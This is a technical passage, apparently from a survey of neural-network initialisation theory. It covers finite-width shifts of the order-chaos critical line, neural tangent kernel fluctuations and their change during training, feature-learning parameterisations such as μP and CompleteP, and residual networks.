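Caesar tested the formula with simulations that do not rely on the expansion. Once the activations of one layer are fixed, the pre-activations of the next are exactly Gaussian, so the simulations can draw them directly without generating weights. At widths 64 and 256, the measured drift agreed with a₁/N to within 2 per cent for q* between 0.02 and 1. At width 16 and q* = 0.02, the expansion failed. It gave −1.02 for N times the drift, while the simulation gave −0.64. In that case, the signal takes more layers to settle than there are neurons in each layer.

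The drift also applies to different pairs of inputs within one network. In 1,000 tanh networks of width 64 on the infinite-width critical line, each tested with 200 pairs of nearby inputs, 93 per cent of the pairs were closer together after 200 layers than at the start.

### How far the line moves

A typical network preserves distances when ln χ₁ = −a₁/N. Meeting this condition requires a change in σ_w² several times larger than the change in χ₁, because raising the weight variance also raises q* and pushes more neurons into saturation. At a bias variance of 0.05, ln χ₁ rises by only about 0.21 per unit of σ_w². The critical weight variance therefore shifts by 1.68/(0.21 N), or about 8/N, which moves it from 1.76 to 1.88 at width 64. The simulated shift at this width was 0.14 instead of the predicted 0.12, and from width 256 upwards the predicted and simulated shifts agreed within the statistical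 error.

Without biases, the shift is larger. Near the zero-signal critical point (1, 0), ln χ₁ grows only as (σ_w² − 1)²/3, so the boundary moves by order 1/√N, to σ_w² = 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256. At σ_w² = 1, the signal in a typical network with Gaussian weights fades by an extra factor of e^(−ℓ/N), which eventually outweighs the slower 1/(2ℓ) decay predicted by the infinite-width theory.

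Orthogonal weights reduce the shift because they preserve the length of every vector, so only the slopes of the activation function make the factors fluctuate. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, a₁ falls to −0.51 and the measured shift is about a quarter as large as with Gaussian weights. The measurements are 13 to 18 per cent below the theoretical values, and Caesar could not explain the discrepancy.

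The same boundary applies to gradients because the end-to-end Jacobian and its transpose have the same singular values, so they stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution. This argument is exact at any width and does not assume that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass.

In tanh networks of width 64, Caesar measured the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output. It was 0.08 times its value at the output on the infinite-width line and 0.83 times on the shifted line. The ratios were nearly the same for the gradient of a real classification loss on handwritten digits.

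### The average network and the typical one

The distance averaged over networks has a different critical point from the typical distance. On the infinite-width line at a bias variance of 0.05, ln D after ℓ layers is approximately Gaussian, with mean −1.68ℓ/N and variance 4.0ℓ/N. For a Gaussian X, the average of e^X is e^(E[X]) multiplied by e^(Var X/2). The average distance therefore grows at a rate of about (−1.68 + 2.0)/N = 0.3/N per layer, while the typical distance shrinks.

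This rate would be zero if the factors were independent with mean 1, as in the example of 1.1 and 0.9. It is positive because fluctuations in the signal's size last for several layers, so large factors tend to occur in consecutive layers. Keeping the average distance constant would require lowering σ_w² by roughly 1.5/N from its infinite-width value. This estimate is rough because a few extreme networks dominate the average. Simulations along the tanh line at widths 64 and 256 gave growth rates between 0.1/N and 0.8/N.

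The mean and median can differ greatly for gradients. In the networks of width 64 on the infinite-width line, the squared gradient 96 layers below the output had a median of 0.076 and a mean of 1.6, relative to the output. Gradients therefore grow slightly when averaged over networks, but vanish in most individual networks.

Caesar uses this distinction to explain the dispute. The calculations concern averages over networks, while a Lyapunov exponent describes a typical network. The calculations also expand at a fixed depth, where a shift of order 1/N would multiply the distance by e^(cℓ/N) ≈ 1 + cℓ/N for some constant c. This factor looks like an ordinary finite-width correction until the depth is comparable to the width, and by then the expansion has broken down. Caesar's own runs reproduce the upward shift, so the explanation is well supported for the simulations. It is less complete for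 the calculations, because Caesar does not carry them to the depths at which the downward shift of the average should appear.

Tamai and colleagues also measured the mean decorrelation over 10,000 critical tanh networks, starting from orthogonal inputs, and found that it fell faster than at infinite width. They fitted the extra decay with a rate μ/N, where μ ≈ 0.66, but did not derive it. This result need not contradict the growth of the average, because their inputs were far apart and compression also mattered. Compression acts most strongly in the networks with the largest distances, which would otherwise keep the average high. Tamai and colleagues suggest a width of at least μL for infinite-width theory to remain a reasonable approximation.

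### Exact results for leaky ReLU

Leaky ReLU acts the same way on large and small signals, which makes stronger results possible. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) studies leaky ReLU networks without biases, at fixed width, as the depth goes to infinity. It proves two results about how the logarithm of the signal's length behaves. By a law of large numbers, this logarithm divided by the number of layers ℓ converges to a constant λ. By a central limit theorem, its fluctuations around λℓ become Gaussian, with a standard deviation proportional to √ℓ.

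For Gaussian weights and a slope α on the negative side, they give an exact integral for λ, which at large width becomes

λ ≈ ½ ln(σ_w²(1 + α²)/2) − C/(4N), with C = (5 − 2α² + 5α⁴)/(1 + α²)².

Under He's rule, the logarithm is zero and λ ≈ −C/(4N), so the typical signal shrinks. This agrees with Caesar's formula, where the drift is 2λ because it describes the squared length.

The law of large numbers fails for plain ReLU because every pre-activation in a layer can be negative by chance. This sets the signal to zero permanently, and in an infinitely deep network it eventually happens. In simulations by Kogler and colleagues, the central limit theorem also failed for the signal's length in tanh networks. This is consistent with the random walk described above, because saturation bounds the length of a tanh signal, while the walk concerns a small distance between two signals.

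The correction is large in very narrow networks. With α = 0.1, He's rule more than halves the typical signal at every layer when the width is 2, but shrinks it by only 2 per cent when the width is 64. Kogler and colleagues propose choosing the weight variance so that λ = 0. They trained networks of width 2 with 60 layers to reproduce a polynomial. With He's rule, the squared error was 3.2, the same as for a network that always outputs zero. With the corrected variance, the error fell to 0.63 after 10,000 steps. It fell to 0.22 when they drew several initialisations and kept the one whose output length was closest to 1.

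The corrected rules again did much better than the standard ones when networks of width 10 with 100 layers were trained on handwritten digits. These networks typically either failed to train or scored above 85 per cent.

Caesar found no such benefit for ReLU networks of width 64 with 96 layers, which reached 49 per cent with He's rule and 48 per cent with the corrected variance. He's rule shrinks the typical length of the signal about sixfold there, compared with more than a millionfold at width 10 and 100 layers. Rescaling the weights changes only the size of a ReLU signal, so it helps only if shrinkage was preventing training.

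### What a fractal boundary means

At infinite width, the boundary between order and chaos is a smooth curve. D'Inverno and colleagues mapped the boundary at finite width, using random networks with 100 neurons per layer, 1,000 layers and the sigmoid-shaped activation erf. For each pair of weight and bias variances on a fine grid, they computed the distance between two inputs at the last layer and checked whether it exceeded a threshold. As they zoomed in, they kept finding smaller islands and inlets along the boundary.

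To measure the irregularity, they counted how many boxes of a given size it takes to cover the boundary. Each time the box size halves, the count doubles for a smooth curve (dimension 1) and quadruples for a filled area (dimension 2). They estimated a dimension of 1.85 for fully connected networks, 1.8 for convolutional ones and about 1.6 for a similar boundary in backpropagation.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024) had earlier found a fractal boundary between learning rates at which training converges and those at which it diverges. The boundary studied by D'Inverno and colleagues concerns only whether information gets through an untrained network. Close to this boundary, a tiny change in the variances can decide whether a particular randomly drawn network merges its inputs.

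The random walk gives an estimate of how wide this unpredictable zone is. The walk's random part is about √(4L/N), and a change in σ_w² alters the drift over L layers by 0.21L times that change. For a tanh network of the same shape at a bias variance of 0.05, the random part equals the change in drift when σ_w² is about 0.03 from the boundary. The boundary itself shifts by 0.08, so the randomness makes it less sharp but does not hide the shift.

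With a fixed random draw, a finite depth and a smooth activation function, the final distance is a smooth function of the two variances. Its boundary must therefore look smooth at fine enough scales, so the measured fractal dimension describes only a limited range of scales. D'Inverno and colleagues report the largest dimension over many thresholds, which favours high values.

### Choosing a point on the line

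Choosing a point on the line involves a trade-off, since a larger q* brings both more nonlinearity and faster compression. To measure the effect of compression, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, with decorrelations between 0.001 and 1, through the same tanh network. Caesar then fitted a smooth curve to the output decorrelations and treated the curve as signal and the scatter around it as noise, which gives an estimate of the transmitted information in bits per pair.

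With 40 layers, the transmitted information stayed constant up to a q* of 0.1 to 0.3 and was as high as in a linear network. This level is approximately ½ log₂(1 + 1.2N/L), where N is the width and L is the depth. At 40 layers, it was 0.8 bits for width 64 and 2.0 bits for width 512, while ReLU networks transmitted only 0.4 and 1.2 bits.

The information began to fall once compression reached about one nat, meaning that the ratio of the largest to the smallest decorrelation had shrunk by a factor of e. According to the compression law, this happens when βL ≈ 2. A decorrelation of 1 then falls to 1/(1 + 2) = ⅓, while one of 0.001 hardly changes, so the ratio shrinks threefold, or by 1.1 nats. Because β grows approximately as q*², the largest suitable q* falls roughly as L^(−1/2), from 0.31 for 32 layers to 0.14 for 96.

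The one-nat limit is empirical. The bits are only a proxy, because the estimate treats the scatter as Gaussian noise. Small training experiments still supported the choice, with the best test accuracy at a compression between 0.5 and 1 nat.

### Does the correction improve training?

Caesar combined the shifted line with this choice of q* in an initialisation rule called Crinit. The rule also scales the first layer's weights so that the signal starts at q*. Standard rules use the same σ_w² for the first layer as for the others, so the signal settles only in later layers.

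The main test used networks of width 64 without normalisation or residual connections, trained for two passes through the MNIST digits. Caesar chose the learning rate separately for each rule and depth, then trained 100 networks. The table gives the mean test accuracy. The rows for the infinite-width line use the same q* and first-layer scaling as Crinit but leave out the width correction.

| Initialisation | 32 layers | 96 layers |
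|---|---|---|
| tanh, Gaussian: LeCun, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, Gaussian: He, σ_w² = 2 | 93.9% | 56.7% |
| tanh, Gaussian: infinite-width line | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, Gaussian: Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal: σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal: infinite-width line | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| tanh, orthogonal: Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |

With 96 layers and Gaussian weights, Crinit beats LeCun's rule by 19 percentage points, but using the infinite-width line without the width correction already gains 18 of them. The remaining difference of 0.9 points has a standard error of 1.2. Caesar therefore attributes most of the gain to the choice of q* and the first layer rather than the width correction. A larger comparison with 32 layers and 1,000 networks per rule showed no difference in accuracy, although networks with the correction needed 4 per cent fewer steps to reach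 85 per cent training accuracy.

The size of the random walk helps explain why the correction matters so little. At a bias variance of 0.05 and L/N = 1.5, the drift lowers ln D by 2.5 over the whole network, and the standard deviation between networks is also about 2.5. Removing the drift therefore changes ln D in a typical network by no more than the usual difference between two random draws. In shallower networks the drift is smaller relative to the spread. Orthogonal weights reduce both the drift and the spread, and in the table they help the deep networks more than the correction does.

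Experiments on Fashion-MNIST isolate the effect of the first layer. In these, Caesar also tuned the weight variance of the standard rules. Crinit was more accurate than the tuned rules in eight of twelve comparisons and statistically equal in the other four. With a standard first layer, Crinit was more accurate in two, statistically equal in nine and less accurate in one. Its smaller first-layer weights help because each gradient step changes them by a larger fraction of their size. Shrinking the inputs instead of the weights produced the same initial signal but removed the advantage.

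The tuning also indirectly supported the shifted line. For tanh networks with Gaussian weights and no biases, the search yielded weight variances of 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the predicted 1.31 and well above the infinite-width value of 1.

No choice of variances worked well for tanh networks with Gaussian weights three times as deep as they were wide. At width 32 and 96 layers, Crinit reached 66 per cent on the digits and the infinite-width line reached 68 per cent. The corrected boundary starts at a q* that compresses the inputs by almost two nats over that depth, while on the infinite-width line the typical distance shrinks too much. A leaky ReLU with its slope matched to the depth avoids this conflict because it has no steady signal to maintain. Of 100 such networks, 22 diverged and the other 78 reached 89 per cent.

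## When the kernel varies between networks or changes during training

The random factors that shift the critical line at finite width also appear in the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Using the NTK to predict training time and test accuracy means assuming that every random network has the same kernel and that training doesn't change it. Both assumptions hold when the width N goes to infinity with the depth L fixed, but they fail on the critical line when L grows in proportion to N. How badly they fail depends on the ratio L/N.

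### How much the kernel differs between networks

Consider the kernel entry of an input with itself, Θ̂(x, x), in a single random ReLU network. The weights of each layer contribute the squared length of the activations that enter the layer, multiplied by the squared length of the gradient that comes back to it. The activations have passed through all the layers below and the gradient through all the layers above, so each contribution is a product of about L random factors. On the critical line, every factor has mean 1. Its relative variance is (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/N, as for the distance between two inputs, and for ReLU this equals 5/N. The mean square of the whole product is therefore

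(1 + 5/N)^L ≈ e^(5L/N).

If L stays fixed, this tends to 1 as N grows, and all networks end up with the same kernel. If L/N stays fixed, the variation remains however wide the network is.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved the corresponding result for the whole kernel entry. In ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2 and biases that start at zero, they found

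E[Θ̂(x, x)²]/E[Θ̂(x, x)]² ≃ e^(5L/N),

where ≃ allows for a factor that stays between two fixed constants for all L and N. The exponential is 1.65 at L/N = 0.1, as with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, and 148 at L/N = 1. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N. One layer of ten neurons then adds as much variation as 100 layers of 1,000.

The unknown constant makes a large difference at these sizes. Seleznova and Kutyniok removed it in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* by working out how strongly the contributions of different layers vary together. Two layers share the activations below the lower one and the gradients above the upper one. In between, one contribution contains activations and the other gradients, whose sizes are only weakly correlated. Each layer in that stretch therefore multiplies the average product of the two contributions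 by 1 + 1/N instead of 1 + 5/N. With r = L/N, averaging over all pairs of layers gives

E[Θ̂²]/E[Θ̂]² → (e^(5r)/2r) [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/4r].

This is their result for the chaotic phase. On the critical line, the biases also contribute, and the formula depends on the input dimension. The table gives the ratio for inputs of length 1 whose dimension equals the width.

| L/N | e^(5L/N) | Critical (σ_w² = 2) | Chaotic (σ_w² > 2) | Ordered (σ_w² < 2) |
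|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1 |
| 1 | 148 | 23 | 56 | 1 |

On the critical line, the standard deviation of the kernel entry is thus about half its mean at L/N = 0.1 and almost five times its mean at L/N = 1. The formulas for the critical line and the chaotic phase both contain e^(5L/N), and at large L/N they differ only by a constant factor (4 in this example), although Seleznova and Kutyniok describe the growth as slower on the critical line.

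A few networks with very large kernels account for much of the spread. If the logarithm of a layer's contribution is roughly Gaussian, its median is e^(−5r/2) times its mean, or 8 per cent of the mean at r = 1. A learning rate computed from the average kernel would then be needlessly small for most networks and far too large for a few.

The ordered phase behaves differently because only the last few layers contribute much to the kernel. At σ_w² = 1.8, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each layer back from the output, so about ten layers supply most of the kernel and the random factors of the others hardly affect it. The second moments that Seleznova and Kutyniok derived give a standard deviation of about 15 per cent of the mean at width 1,000, no matter how many layers are added. This percentage rises as σ_w² approaches 2, because more layers then contribute.

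But their theorem depends on trainable biases. The biases start at zero, so in the ordered phase the signal and the weights' contribution to the kernel both shrink with depth. What remains is the biases' contribution, which is almost the same for all pairs of inputs. Without trainable biases, changing σ_w in a ReLU network only rescales the output, so the relative variation of the kernel could not depend on the phase.

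The contrast between the phases also appears when the initial biases are nonzero. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok drew 200 random networks for each setting, with tanh or ReLU activations, widths from 50 to 500 and σ_b² = 1. In the ordered phase, the kernel varied little between networks at any depth. In the chaotic phase, the variation grew with depth, and for ReLU it grew exponentially in L/N, though shallow networks still had nearly deterministic kernels.

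### How much training changes the kernel

A kernel that differs between networks could still stay fixed while each network trains. Multiplying a network's output by a large constant and reducing the learning rate to match makes training nearly linear, but leaves the kernel's relative variation between networks unchanged. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, the constant must grow exponentially with depth for training to become nearly linear in deep chaotic networks.

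Hanin and Nica computed the average change in Θ̂(x, x) after one gradient step on the single example x, for critical ReLU networks trained on squared error. For an input of length 1 and dimension d, the change relative to the kernel is of order

η (L²/(N d)) e^(5L/N).

If the squared length of the input is d instead, the change is of order ηL²/N for moderate L/N. The largest stable learning rate on the critical line falls as 1/L, so the relative change in one step at that rate is of order L/N. The ratio L/N therefore controls both how much the kernel varies between networks and how far it moves in such a step.

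Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that, as depth and width grow together, the kernel's relative change in the first training step vanishes in the ordered phase and grows without limit in the chaotic phase. The theorem assumes a constant learning rate, but the largest stable rate in the chaotic phase shrinks exponentially with depth, so part of the divergence comes from taking steps that are far too large.

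*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) includes experiments that tracked the NTK throughout training. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 256 on 128 handwritten digits, using plain gradient descent and squared error. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵ for every network, chosen to stay below the theoretical limit at all settings. Training ran for at most 100,000 steps and stopped earlier if the loss had not fallen by at least 10⁻⁷ in 100 consecutive steps. They then divided the size of the change in the NTK matrix by the size of the initial matrix.

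In the ordered phase, this relative change was small at every depth. In the chaotic phase, it was substantial and increased with depth, so the fixed kernel was a good approximation only for shallow networks. Close to the critical line, the change was larger than in the ordered phase but remained well below 1 even in deep networks. They conclude that the infinite-width theory holds for ordered networks of any depth and for chaotic networks with a small L/N.

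The theory therefore holds for deep networks mainly where they are hard to train. When a network learns little, its kernel has little chance to change. Short training does not explain the result, however, because the networks that trained for more steps mostly had smaller kernel changes.

A later experiment shows that the kernel can change during training even in the ordered phase. In the 2022 paper, Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on handwritten digits, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter. The weight variances were 1, 2 and 2.2. At the start, a kernel entry for two images did not depend on whether they showed the same digit. During training, entries for images of the same digit became larger than entries for different digits. This class structure formed fastest early in training, and networks in which it was clearer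 tended to perform better. The theorem about the first step of plain gradient descent therefore does not guarantee a constant kernel over a full run with another optimiser.

### Why the fixed kernel still predicted the phases

These results seem to conflict with the convolutional experiments of Xiao and colleagues, in which finite-width networks failed at the depths the fixed kernel predicts, in both the chaotic and ordered phases. Trained networks have agreed most closely with the infinite-width formulas when they were shallow or very wide, such as the networks with three hidden layers used by Lee, Xiao and colleagues, or those of width 2,048 used by Novak and colleagues. At 20 layers, the networks of width 256 in the 2020 experiments had an L/N of 0.08, enough for the kernel to vary noticeably in the chaotic phase.

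The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Xiao and colleagues measured the depth at which accuracy collapses, which depends on quantities that grow or shrink exponentially with depth. At χ₁ = 1.2, the kernel's diagonal doubles about every four layers, so a factor-of-two error in the kernel shifts the predicted depth by only about four layers. Predicting the output of a particular trained network requires a much more accurate kernel.

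In the chaotic phase, generalisation fails at shallow depths. For the sine network at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (2, 0), the prediction on new inputs decays with a depth scale of about 3.5 layers, so it is negligible after 20 or 30 layers. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the ratio of depth to width, L/N, is then only 0.02 or 0.03. A changing kernel might still have restored generalisation in such networks, but it did not do so in those of Xiao and colleagues.

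The fixed kernel is less accurate on the critical line, where the predicted loss of information is so slow that depth can approach width before the loss takes effect. For example, the 300-layer critical networks of Hayou and colleagues learned even though their linear approximation failed.

### Lazy training and the case for a small L/N

Training with a fixed kernel is called lazy training. The network keeps the features it had at random initialisation, and the data determine only how it combines them. In feature learning, the kernel changes, so inputs can become more or less similar in ways that suit the task.

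St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that this division is too simple. They found that in very wide ReLU networks, the change in each hidden neuron's activation shrinks to zero as width grows, but the length of the whole vector of changes does not. This would happen if each of N activations moved by about 1/√N, because the squares would add up to a constant. The activation vector itself has a length proportional to √N, so the relative change is still negligible and barely affects the kernel, which averages over neurons. Their result shows that activations in a lazy network do change collectively, but the fixed-kernel description still holds at infinite width.

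Roberts and Yaida look for feature learning at finite width instead. Gradient descent changes the kernel through the kernel's derivative with respect to the parameters, which has no effect at infinite width. They identify eight ratios that determine how much finite width alters a trained network's predictions, and find that these ratios grow in proportion to L/N, the ratio of depth to width, apart from one subdominant term. This comparison requires criticality, because exponential growth or decay with depth would otherwise obscure the finite-width correction.

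The ratio L/N also measures the random variation between networks, which adds noise without any benefit. A network is lazy if L/N is close to zero, but if it is close to 1, the kernel depends heavily on the random draw and the theory's expansion breaks down. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) concludes that successful networks are wide and deep, with a small but nonzero ratio of depth to width. Hanin and Nica likewise conjecture a regime of "weak feature learning", in which the network is stable enough to train and flexible enough to adapt its kernel. For fully connected networks, it is well established how variation between networks and kernel change during training scale, but the claim that the balance between them determines the best shape is a conjecture.

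### Orthogonal weights reduce the noise

Depth comparable to width might be less of a problem if orthogonal weights could suppress the noise. Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, tested this by examining how the squares of two pre-activations in the same layer vary together across random networks. With Gaussian weights, the covariance of these squares is positive in deeper layers, because some networks have large signals throughout a layer and others have small ones. This covariance, divided by the square of the signal's variance, grows in proportion to ℓ/N.

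In a linear network with orthogonal weights, the relative covariance is −2/N at every depth. The weights fix the length of the signal, so a large value in one neuron leaves less for the others. Day and colleagues proved that the relative covariance in critical tanh networks approaches the same value as depth increases. For ReLU it is (3ℓ − 5)/N, which still grows with depth, but more slowly than with Gaussian weights, where it is about 5ℓ/N. At layer 10 and width 100, the relative covariance is 0.25 for ReLU and about −0.02 for tanh. Simulations of 1,000 networks of this width agreed with the formulas, except for deviations in the deeper layers, which were largest for ReLU.

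Day and colleagues then measured the quantities that describe how the NTK varies between networks and how it will change during training. In tanh networks, all of these quantities levelled off at about 20 layers with orthogonal weights but kept growing with Gaussian weights. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, the two performed almost identically at small L/N. At L/N near 1, networks with orthogonal weights performed better and their kernel fluctuated less during training.

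They speculate that orthogonal weights preserve feature learning while reducing noise. The measurements support the reduction in noise more directly than the preservation of feature learning. The quantities that drive feature learning also stopped growing with depth, so adding layers to a very wide orthogonal network may not make the kernel change more during training. The argument for a best ratio of depth to width no longer applies, because it relied on the positive covariance.

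### Parameterisations that keep the kernel moving

Roberts and Yaida treat feature learning as a correction that disappears as the network widens. In a network with one hidden layer and the NTK parameterisation, the output is a sum over N neurons multiplied by 1/√N. The gradient with respect to each pre-activation is then of order 1/√N, so each pre-activation changes by order 1/√N in a training step. These N changes, each multiplied by another 1/√N, still add up to a finite change in the output. A different scaling of the output and the learning rate prevents feature learning from disappearing.

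If we replace the factor 1/√N at the output with 1/N and multiply the learning rate by N, the gradient with respect to each pre-activation shrinks to order 1/N, but the larger learning rate makes the pre-activation change by order 1. The output also changes by order 1, since it averages over N changes of that size. Because the changes in the pre-activations do not vanish as the width grows, the kernel changes during training too. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this idea to deeper networks. It also keeps good learning rates approximately constant as width grows, so one can tune a narrow network and reuse its settings in a wide one.

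Growing depth raises the problem again. Dey, Zhang and colleagues studied it in transformers, the networks behind language models, in *Don't be lazy* (2025). A transformer consists of blocks whose outputs are added to a running signal h:

h^(ℓ+1) = h^(ℓ) + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h^(ℓ)).

The exponent α determines how strongly each of the L blocks contributes. If α is below ½, the initial signal grows without limit as blocks are added. If it is above 1, the blocks don't contribute enough during training. For α from ½ to 1, a layer is defined as lazy if, as width and depth grow, the change caused by updating some of its parameters or those of earlier layers approaches the change in its linear approximation.

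They illustrate the effect of α with a block of width one, F(h) = w₂w₁h. For all L blocks together to change the signal by a finite amount, each must change it by about 1/L, so training must change w₁ and w₂ by about L^(α−1). The change in the block's contribution then has two parts:

linear part: L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = L^(−1),
nonlinear part: L^(−α) × L^(2(α−1)) = L^(α−2).

The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is L^(α−1). At α = ½ this ratio is 1/√L, so at 100 blocks the nonlinear part is about a tenth as large as the linear part. Only α = 1 keeps the two parts comparable at every depth. Dey and colleagues combine this choice with matching rules for the optimiser and the other parameters, and call the resulting parameterisation CompleteP.

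The best learning rate and initial weight scale for a two-layer transformer remained the best in models with up to 128 layers only when α = 1, the setting called CompleteP. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8 per cent less computation than μP at the best shape for both, 32 layers of width 1,984. With 179 layers of width 832, the saving was 34.4 per cent. Setting α = ½ required 20 to 24 per cent more computation than μP. CompleteP also stayed within 1 per cent of the best loss in deeper, narrower models, with a width only about 12 times the depth, compared with 39 times for μP.

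The improvement is substantial, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of laziness. Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap with μP at large depth to settings that no longer fit. All the methods reused settings from a shallow model, which put any method whose best settings change with depth at a disadvantage. The argument about nonlinear terms explains why the settings might change at α = ½. Measuring how much lazy layers alone hurt performance would require separate tuning at each depth.

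### How long the initial scale matters

If training moves a network far from its starting point, the initial variances may stop mattering. Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) by training residual networks on CIFAR-10 from initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, using ten random seeds per scale. They measured the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

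In a nine-layer network trained with plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5 per cent of the training images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread of about 26 percentage points. Under the same conditions, the adaptive optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon reduced the spread to between 4 and 5 points.

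SGD could also lose its dependence on the initial scale. With a learning rate ten times as high and a strong penalty on large weights, the spread fell to 0.3 points. With a well-tuned standard recipe, including momentum, weight decay and augmented images, the spread disappeared and accuracy reached 94.2 per cent. Das and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated strength of regularisation rather than the number of passes through the data. Weight decay of strength λ, for example, acts on a timescale set by λ times the sum of the learning rates so far.

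In a network with 110 layers, the spread under SGD was 20.4 points, slightly smaller than with nine layers, but the kind of failure changed. When the initial scale was large, the shallow networks fitted the training images but generalised badly, while the deep networks increasingly failed to fit them.

All the main experiments used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer and so largely cancels the effect of the weight scale on the initial function. The scale still determines how quickly training can change the direction of the weights, because a step of a given size changes large weights by a smaller fraction. The results therefore show how long the size of the initial weights affects training, but they provide little evidence about how long starting on or off the critical line affects a network without batch normalisation. If such a network starts far from the line,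 it may never learn enough for the effect of its starting point to disappear.

### Which critical conditions survive

The condition χ₁ = 1 describes a random network before its first training step, so it does not depend on whether the kernel later stays fixed. It also applies to μP, which keeps the hidden-weight variance proportional to 1/N. The smaller output factor reduces the gradients of all hidden layers equally and does not change how they grow or shrink from one layer to the next. Dey and colleagues therefore keep stable initial signals as their first requirement, although they reject lazy training. At finite width the boundary needs its usual correction, and at large L/N an individual network can still have vanishing or exploding gradients by chance.

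The NTK at initialisation still determines how the outputs respond to a sufficiently small first step of gradient descent, provided that one uses the actual network's kernel instead of the average. Forecasts for the rest of training based on the condition number (m + 2)/2 or the 1/ℓ decay of the mean predictor assume that the initial kernel governs every later step. Once the kernel acquires class structure through training, a critical network may generalise at depths where its initial kernel predicts failure. A change in the kernel does not guarantee this, since the kernels of deep chaotic networks change considerably and these networks can still do no better than chance on new images.

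## Residual connections, normalisation, dropout and attention

The critical conditions so far apply to plain networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer below. Modern networks usually contain residual connections, normalisation, dropout or attention, and each changes the kernel recursions. Residual connections combined with normalisation largely remove the need to tune the weight variance, but dropout and attention can destroy information even if the fully connected layers are exactly critical.

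### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer's own computation, called the branch, becomes a correction to a running signal. If a constant s multiplies the branch, then

z_i^(ℓ+1)(x) = z_i^(ℓ)(x) + s [(σ_w/√N) Σ_j ω_ij φ(z_j^(ℓ)(x)) + σ_b β_i].

The branch's weights have mean zero and are independent of the incoming signal, so products of signal and branch average to zero. What remains is

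K^(ℓ+1) = K^(ℓ) + s² (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²),

Θ^(ℓ+1) = (1 + s² σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]) Θ^(ℓ) + s² (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²).

The mean squared gradient changes by a factor of 1 + s² σ_w² E[φ′(u)²] per layer. This factor is always greater than 1, so gradients cannot vanish on average, but no choice of variances makes them exactly stable.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed fully connected networks with s = 1, no normalisation and two weight matrices in each branch. They proved that correlations in these tanh and ReLU networks approach their limit as a power of depth, whereas correlations in a plain tanh network off the critical line approach theirs exponentially.

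The tanh case shows why. Each branch adds at most σ_w² + σ_b² to the variance, so q grows in proportion to ℓ. After many layers the new contribution is only about 1/ℓ of the total and can change the correlation by only that much. With σ_b = 0 and most neurons saturated, tanh behaves like the sign function, for which E[φ(u)φ(v)] = (2/π) arcsin c, so

c^(ℓ+1) − c^(ℓ) ≈ ((2/π) arcsin c^(ℓ) − c^(ℓ))/ℓ.

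A small correlation therefore falls as ℓ^(−0.36). It shrinks by a factor of about five between 10 and 1,000 layers, whereas in the plain chaotic sine network at (2, 0) it shrinks by the same factor in about 16 layers.

Gradients in these tanh networks still grow, though less than exponentially. Only unsaturated neurons pass gradients through the branch, and their share falls as 1/√q, and therefore as 1/√ℓ. Each layer thus multiplies the mean squared gradient by a factor of the form 1 + constant/√ℓ, which gives a total growth of e^(constant × √L) over L layers. With σ_w = 1, no biases and an initial variance of 1, the mean squared gradient grows about 40,000-fold over 100 layers and 10¹⁵-fold over 1,000. In a plain network with χ₁ = 1.1, it grows 14,000-fold and 10⁴¹-fold, so the residual connections help mainly at great depth.

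With ReLU, the branch grows along with the signal. With σ_w² = 2, s = 1 and no biases, the variance doubles in every layer and reaches 10¹⁵ times its initial value after 50 layers. The correlation becomes the average of its old value and the value a plain ReLU layer would produce, so inputs merge about half as fast. A pair that starts at 0.5 has a correlation of 0.965 after 50 layers, compared with 0.989 in the plain network.

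The gradient of the signal doubles with each layer back from the output, but Yang and Schoenholz found that the weight gradients are about the same size in every layer. The forward and backward growth factors multiply to 2^L at every layer. One learning rate therefore suits all layers, though it has to shrink exponentially with the network's depth.

Yang and Schoenholz also trained such networks on handwritten digits to find which property of the initialisation best predicted test performance. For tanh networks it was the growth of the gradients, with less growth giving better performance. For ReLU networks it was the distance between two inputs at the last layer, and performance improved as this distance increased, until the numbers became too large for the computer. Both quantities depend on depth as well as on the variances, so the best variances change with depth, and no fixed rule such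 as Glorot's or He's can be best for residual networks of every depth.

### Scaling the branches by 1/√L

Setting s = 1/√L builds this dependence on depth into the architecture. In a ReLU network without biases, the variance then grows over the whole network by

(1 + σ_w²/(2L))^L ≈ e^(σ_w²/2),

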